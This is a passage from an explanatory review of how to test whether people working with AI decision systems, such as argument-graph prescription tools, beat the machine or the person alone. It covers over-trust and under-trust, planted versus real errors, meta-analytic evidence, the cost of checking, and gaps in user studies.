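| Pair's score | 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 | 80 + 12 − 16 = 76 |
| Over-trust (wrong answers followed) | 8 of 20, or 40% | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Under-trust (right answers rejected) | 8 of 80, or 10% | 16 of 80, or 20% |
| Machine accuracy above which users lower the score | 86% | 75% |

The pair beats the machine only if people fix more errors than they introduce. This is Lee's rule for whether a challenge makes a model more accurate, applied to people. If $a$ is the machine's accuracy, $o$ the rate of over-trust and $u$ the rate of under-trust, the pair does better than the machine when

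$$
a<\frac{1-o}{(1-o)+u}.
$$

When a question has more than two possible answers, $1-o$ has to be replaced by the share of errors that people change to the right answer, because someone can reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

A hundred cases are too few to show whether users fix more errors than they introduce. If users were equally likely to do either, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. Even 500 cases with the same proportions, 60 fixes and 40 new errors, would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

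The score also counts all errors equally. Suppose each of the machine's 20 errors is a dangerous prescription, and overturning a right answer only delays a drug by a day. The pair that scores 76 lets through 8 dangerous prescriptions instead of 20, and patients might well prefer it. The tester should therefore report missed machine errors and overturned right answers separately.

### What to compare the pair with

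A score of 84 is no achievement if the doctor would have scored 88 without the machine. A full test needs at least these conditions:

- the person alone;
- the machine alone, with and without its argument graph, since building the graph can change its accuracy;
- the person with the machine's recommendation but no arguments;
- the person with the recommendation and the arguments;
- the person alone, with as much time as the arguments take to read and discuss.

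The condition without arguments shows whether the arguments add anything. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's predictions, but no more accurate. People who saw only the predictions already followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations.

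Giving each group equal time matters because thinking for longer may help by itself. In the study of university applicants by Ma and colleagues, people who worked alone took a median of 23 seconds, while those who discussed each case with the AI took about ten times as long. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the discussion from that of the extra time.

The tester should also use one set of cases to find out whether the person or the machine does better alone, and another to compare that winner with the two working together. Using the same cases for both gives an unfair advantage to whichever one got lucky on them.

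### Why satisfaction can't stand in for performance

Asking users whether the system helps is much easier than testing it, but their answers may not be reliable. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 43 of the 48 people in the discussion group said it helped them make better-informed decisions, yet the group was less satisfied than people who worked alone. People who saw the AI's explanations without a discussion were more confident than those who worked alone, but no more accurate.

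In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them first the AI's answer and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after the answer and was still about 49 per cent after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

Ratings sometimes agree with performance. When Cohen and colleagues used logic questions from a law school admission test, the most accurate group also gave the highest ratings. But with Graphionale's argument graphs, people preferred whichever format helped them less. A hospital that has only ratings can't tell whether they match performance. Ratings are still worth collecting, because doctors may stop opening a display they dislike.

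### How planted errors can mislead

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared. In one experiment, when it appeared in 10 per cent of items, individuals missed it more than half the time. In the mathematics study by Zhou and colleagues, nine of every ten solutions contained a mistake, so its high detection rates are weak evidence of how many errors people would catch in a hospital whose system errs once in twenty cases. A tester who plants many errors can compare two displays with few cases. Estimating how many errors doctors will catch on the ward takes far more cases, because the tester has to plant errors at about the real rate.

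Planted errors may also differ in kind from a model's own mistakes, which may be harder to see. Each faulty mathematics solution contained one of nine types of error, such as a miscalculation or a wrong unit. Graphionale's developers produced faulty reasoning by having a model defend an answer they knew was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no warning. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault.

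Tests can also use real errors instead of planted ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested AI critics on mistakes that language models had made naturally in code. A hospital could similarly collect past cases in which its system was wrong, but the collection would contain only errors that somebody noticed. People can miss many errors. The OpenAI critics also found hundreds in training data that people had rated "flawless". The best test therefore uses both real and planted errors, including some planted ones designed to be hard to notice.

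### Whether pairs beat the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that mostly did not involve argument graphs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g=-0.23$).

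The average combines very different results, depending on whether people or the AI were stronger. When people were better, the pair did better than either alone ($g=0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance ($g=-0.54$). Two tasks from one of the experiments show this pattern, even though they used the same interface and the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
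|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain why a person and a machine together could identify birds better than either could alone, when averaging their abilities would have produced a score between the two.

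Results also differed significantly between two kinds of task. Pairs showed a loss when they chose from a fixed set of options ($g=-0.27$) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image ($g=0.19$), though that gain rests on only 34 results and could be chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The overall loss is less certain for the later experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023.

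Newer AI has not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g=-0.35$). This loss looks larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown whether the person made the AI's performance worse. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

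Pairs came closer to beating the better partner when people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, but it fits the drug case, where the system can search the guidelines while the doctor examines the patient.

Some recent experiments did find gains:

- *Stock control.* In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model both had help from a standard ordering algorithm. Working together, they scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two.
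- *Diagnosis.* The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI. The explanation it gives is that people and machines make different errors, which cancel out. That could work without any discussion between them.
- *Code review.* McAleese and colleagues found that people working with AI critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.
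- *Logic questions.* People who saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 answered 72.5 per cent of the law school questions correctly, and the AI alone 60 per cent.

The last result is the closest to reasoning with arguments, and it shows why the AI's accuracy matters. Cohen and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI got six out of ten right. People kept 89.2 per cent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones. If those rates held, people's changes would lower the overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 81 per cent of the time. The experiment had no group that answered these questions without AI, so people with the AI may have done no better than they would have alone.

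### The time that checking takes

Checking an answer is worthwhile only if it costs less than the errors it prevents. If $q$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that a check catches, and $L$ the time lost when an error gets through, a check that takes time $t$ pays off when

$$
t < q\,d\,L .
$$

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a test in which one AI model reviewed drafts by another. A full check took 27 minutes. At an error rate of 5 per cent and a loss of 600 minutes per missed error, skipping the check lost an expected 30 minutes, so checking was just worthwhile. If the error rate fell to 2 per cent and the loss per error stayed the same, skipping the check would lose only 12 minutes on average, less than the check takes. When an error in a prescription could be fatal, the loss is so large that checking is worthwhile even if errors are very rare.

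In another part of that test, a cheap model wrote drafts and a stronger one reviewed them. This took about three times as long as having the stronger model do the work alone, and no errors got through either way. Paying for a better model can therefore be a better use of money than adding a check, though the test involved no human reviewers.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also require different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's, so the first system needed about a third more checking.

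Direct editing may reduce the effort of correcting a model's reasoning. *Vis-CoT* (2025) describes an interface in which users cut faulty steps from a model's reasoning and add their own. Users made an average of 2.1 changes per task, and final answers became more accurate. With ordinary text, they had to ask repeatedly for a whole new answer. Vasileiou and colleagues' question about time remains open for argument graphs that compute a decision.

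### If the machine is usually right

As models improve, the case for human influence seems to get weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where the AI is already stronger and the answers can be checked, people have repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. The same would happen in the 100-case example if the machine got 95 answers right and its users still fixed 60 per cent of its errors and overturned 10 per cent of its right answers. They would fix 3 errors and introduce 9 or 10, so the pair would score about 88. To match the machine alone, they could overturn only about 3 of the 95 right answers.

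People might learn to overrule a better machine less often, but they might also stop looking for its mistakes. The objection seems correct for a task like spotting fake hotel reviews, where the machine has all the information the person has. In such tasks, people would do more good by auditing samples than by ruling on each case.

The objection is much weaker when the person has information the machine lacks. Even the best model can't find a pregnancy in a record that doesn't mention it. Accuracy tests can hide this problem, because the experts who write the answer key often work from the same incomplete record. The test then marks an answer as correct even though it would harm the real patient.

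How people exert their influence also matters. A doctor who adds "the patient is pregnant" changes the advice only where pregnancy is relevant, whereas a button that overrides the recommendation takes effect whether or not the doctor has a good reason. The system can also ask for help selectively. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on their visual puzzles would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5 if the AI's answer had stood whenever the AI was clearly more confident in it than in the next best, and the person had decided the rest. They calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the approach still needs a proper trial.

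Testers can also mistake a difference in values for an error. The patient who drives for a living may choose the slower drug to stay alert. If testers assume that speed matters most, they will count her choice as under-trust, although she has made no mistake. Accuracy has no clear meaning until she has said what she wants, so testers should let users state their priorities before anyone decides which answer is right.

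Legitimacy can also justify a hearing that doesn't make decisions more accurate. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes her reasons and a chance to answer them, even if its predictions are excellent and most appeals fail. She has to live with the decision, and the bank's high average accuracy doesn't excuse a mistake in her case. But being heard doesn't entitle her to win, and if the bank gives way to unjustified objections, it treats less persistent applicants unfairly. It should measure how many errors its appeals process introduces and decide openly whether that number is acceptable.

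### Which systems real users have challenged

Few tests have let people change an argument-based system's reasoning and then measured whether the decisions got better.

| System | Who challenged it | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion system by Ma and colleagues | 48 people, in their own words | Accuracy, over-trust, under-trust and time |
| Vis-CoT | Users who cut and added reasoning steps | Accuracy and number of changes |
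| Hippo | 16 people who edited a tree of topics | Ratings, including sense of control |
| Dialogue about the robot Roomie | 48 people, who could ask questions but not change its position | Understanding |
| ArgEval | Its developers, using one invented patient | Accuracy on 360 invented patients |
| BoardroomAI | Nobody; software generated the changes | Whether the right conclusions changed |
| Searches for new link weights or base scores | Nobody; the graphs were random | Whether the search reached its target |
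| ArgLLM-App | Nobody | No test with users |

The discussion system, Vis-CoT and Hippo all let real people influence the machine, but none calculates its decision from an argument graph. ArgEval and ArgLLM-App do calculate decisions this way, but Dejl and colleagues report no test of either with outside users. So the evidence that people can use arguments to improve decisions comes from different systems than the evidence that a correction reliably changes the result.

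ArgEval would be a good place to combine the two. The ArgEval paper leaves user studies to future work. In such a study, oncologists who didn't know the right answers would look for faults in the recommendations for some patients and correct the general graph. The researchers would then run the corrected graph on patients the oncologists hadn't seen, and compare the results with those of the original graph and of oncologists who had spent the same time working without the graph.
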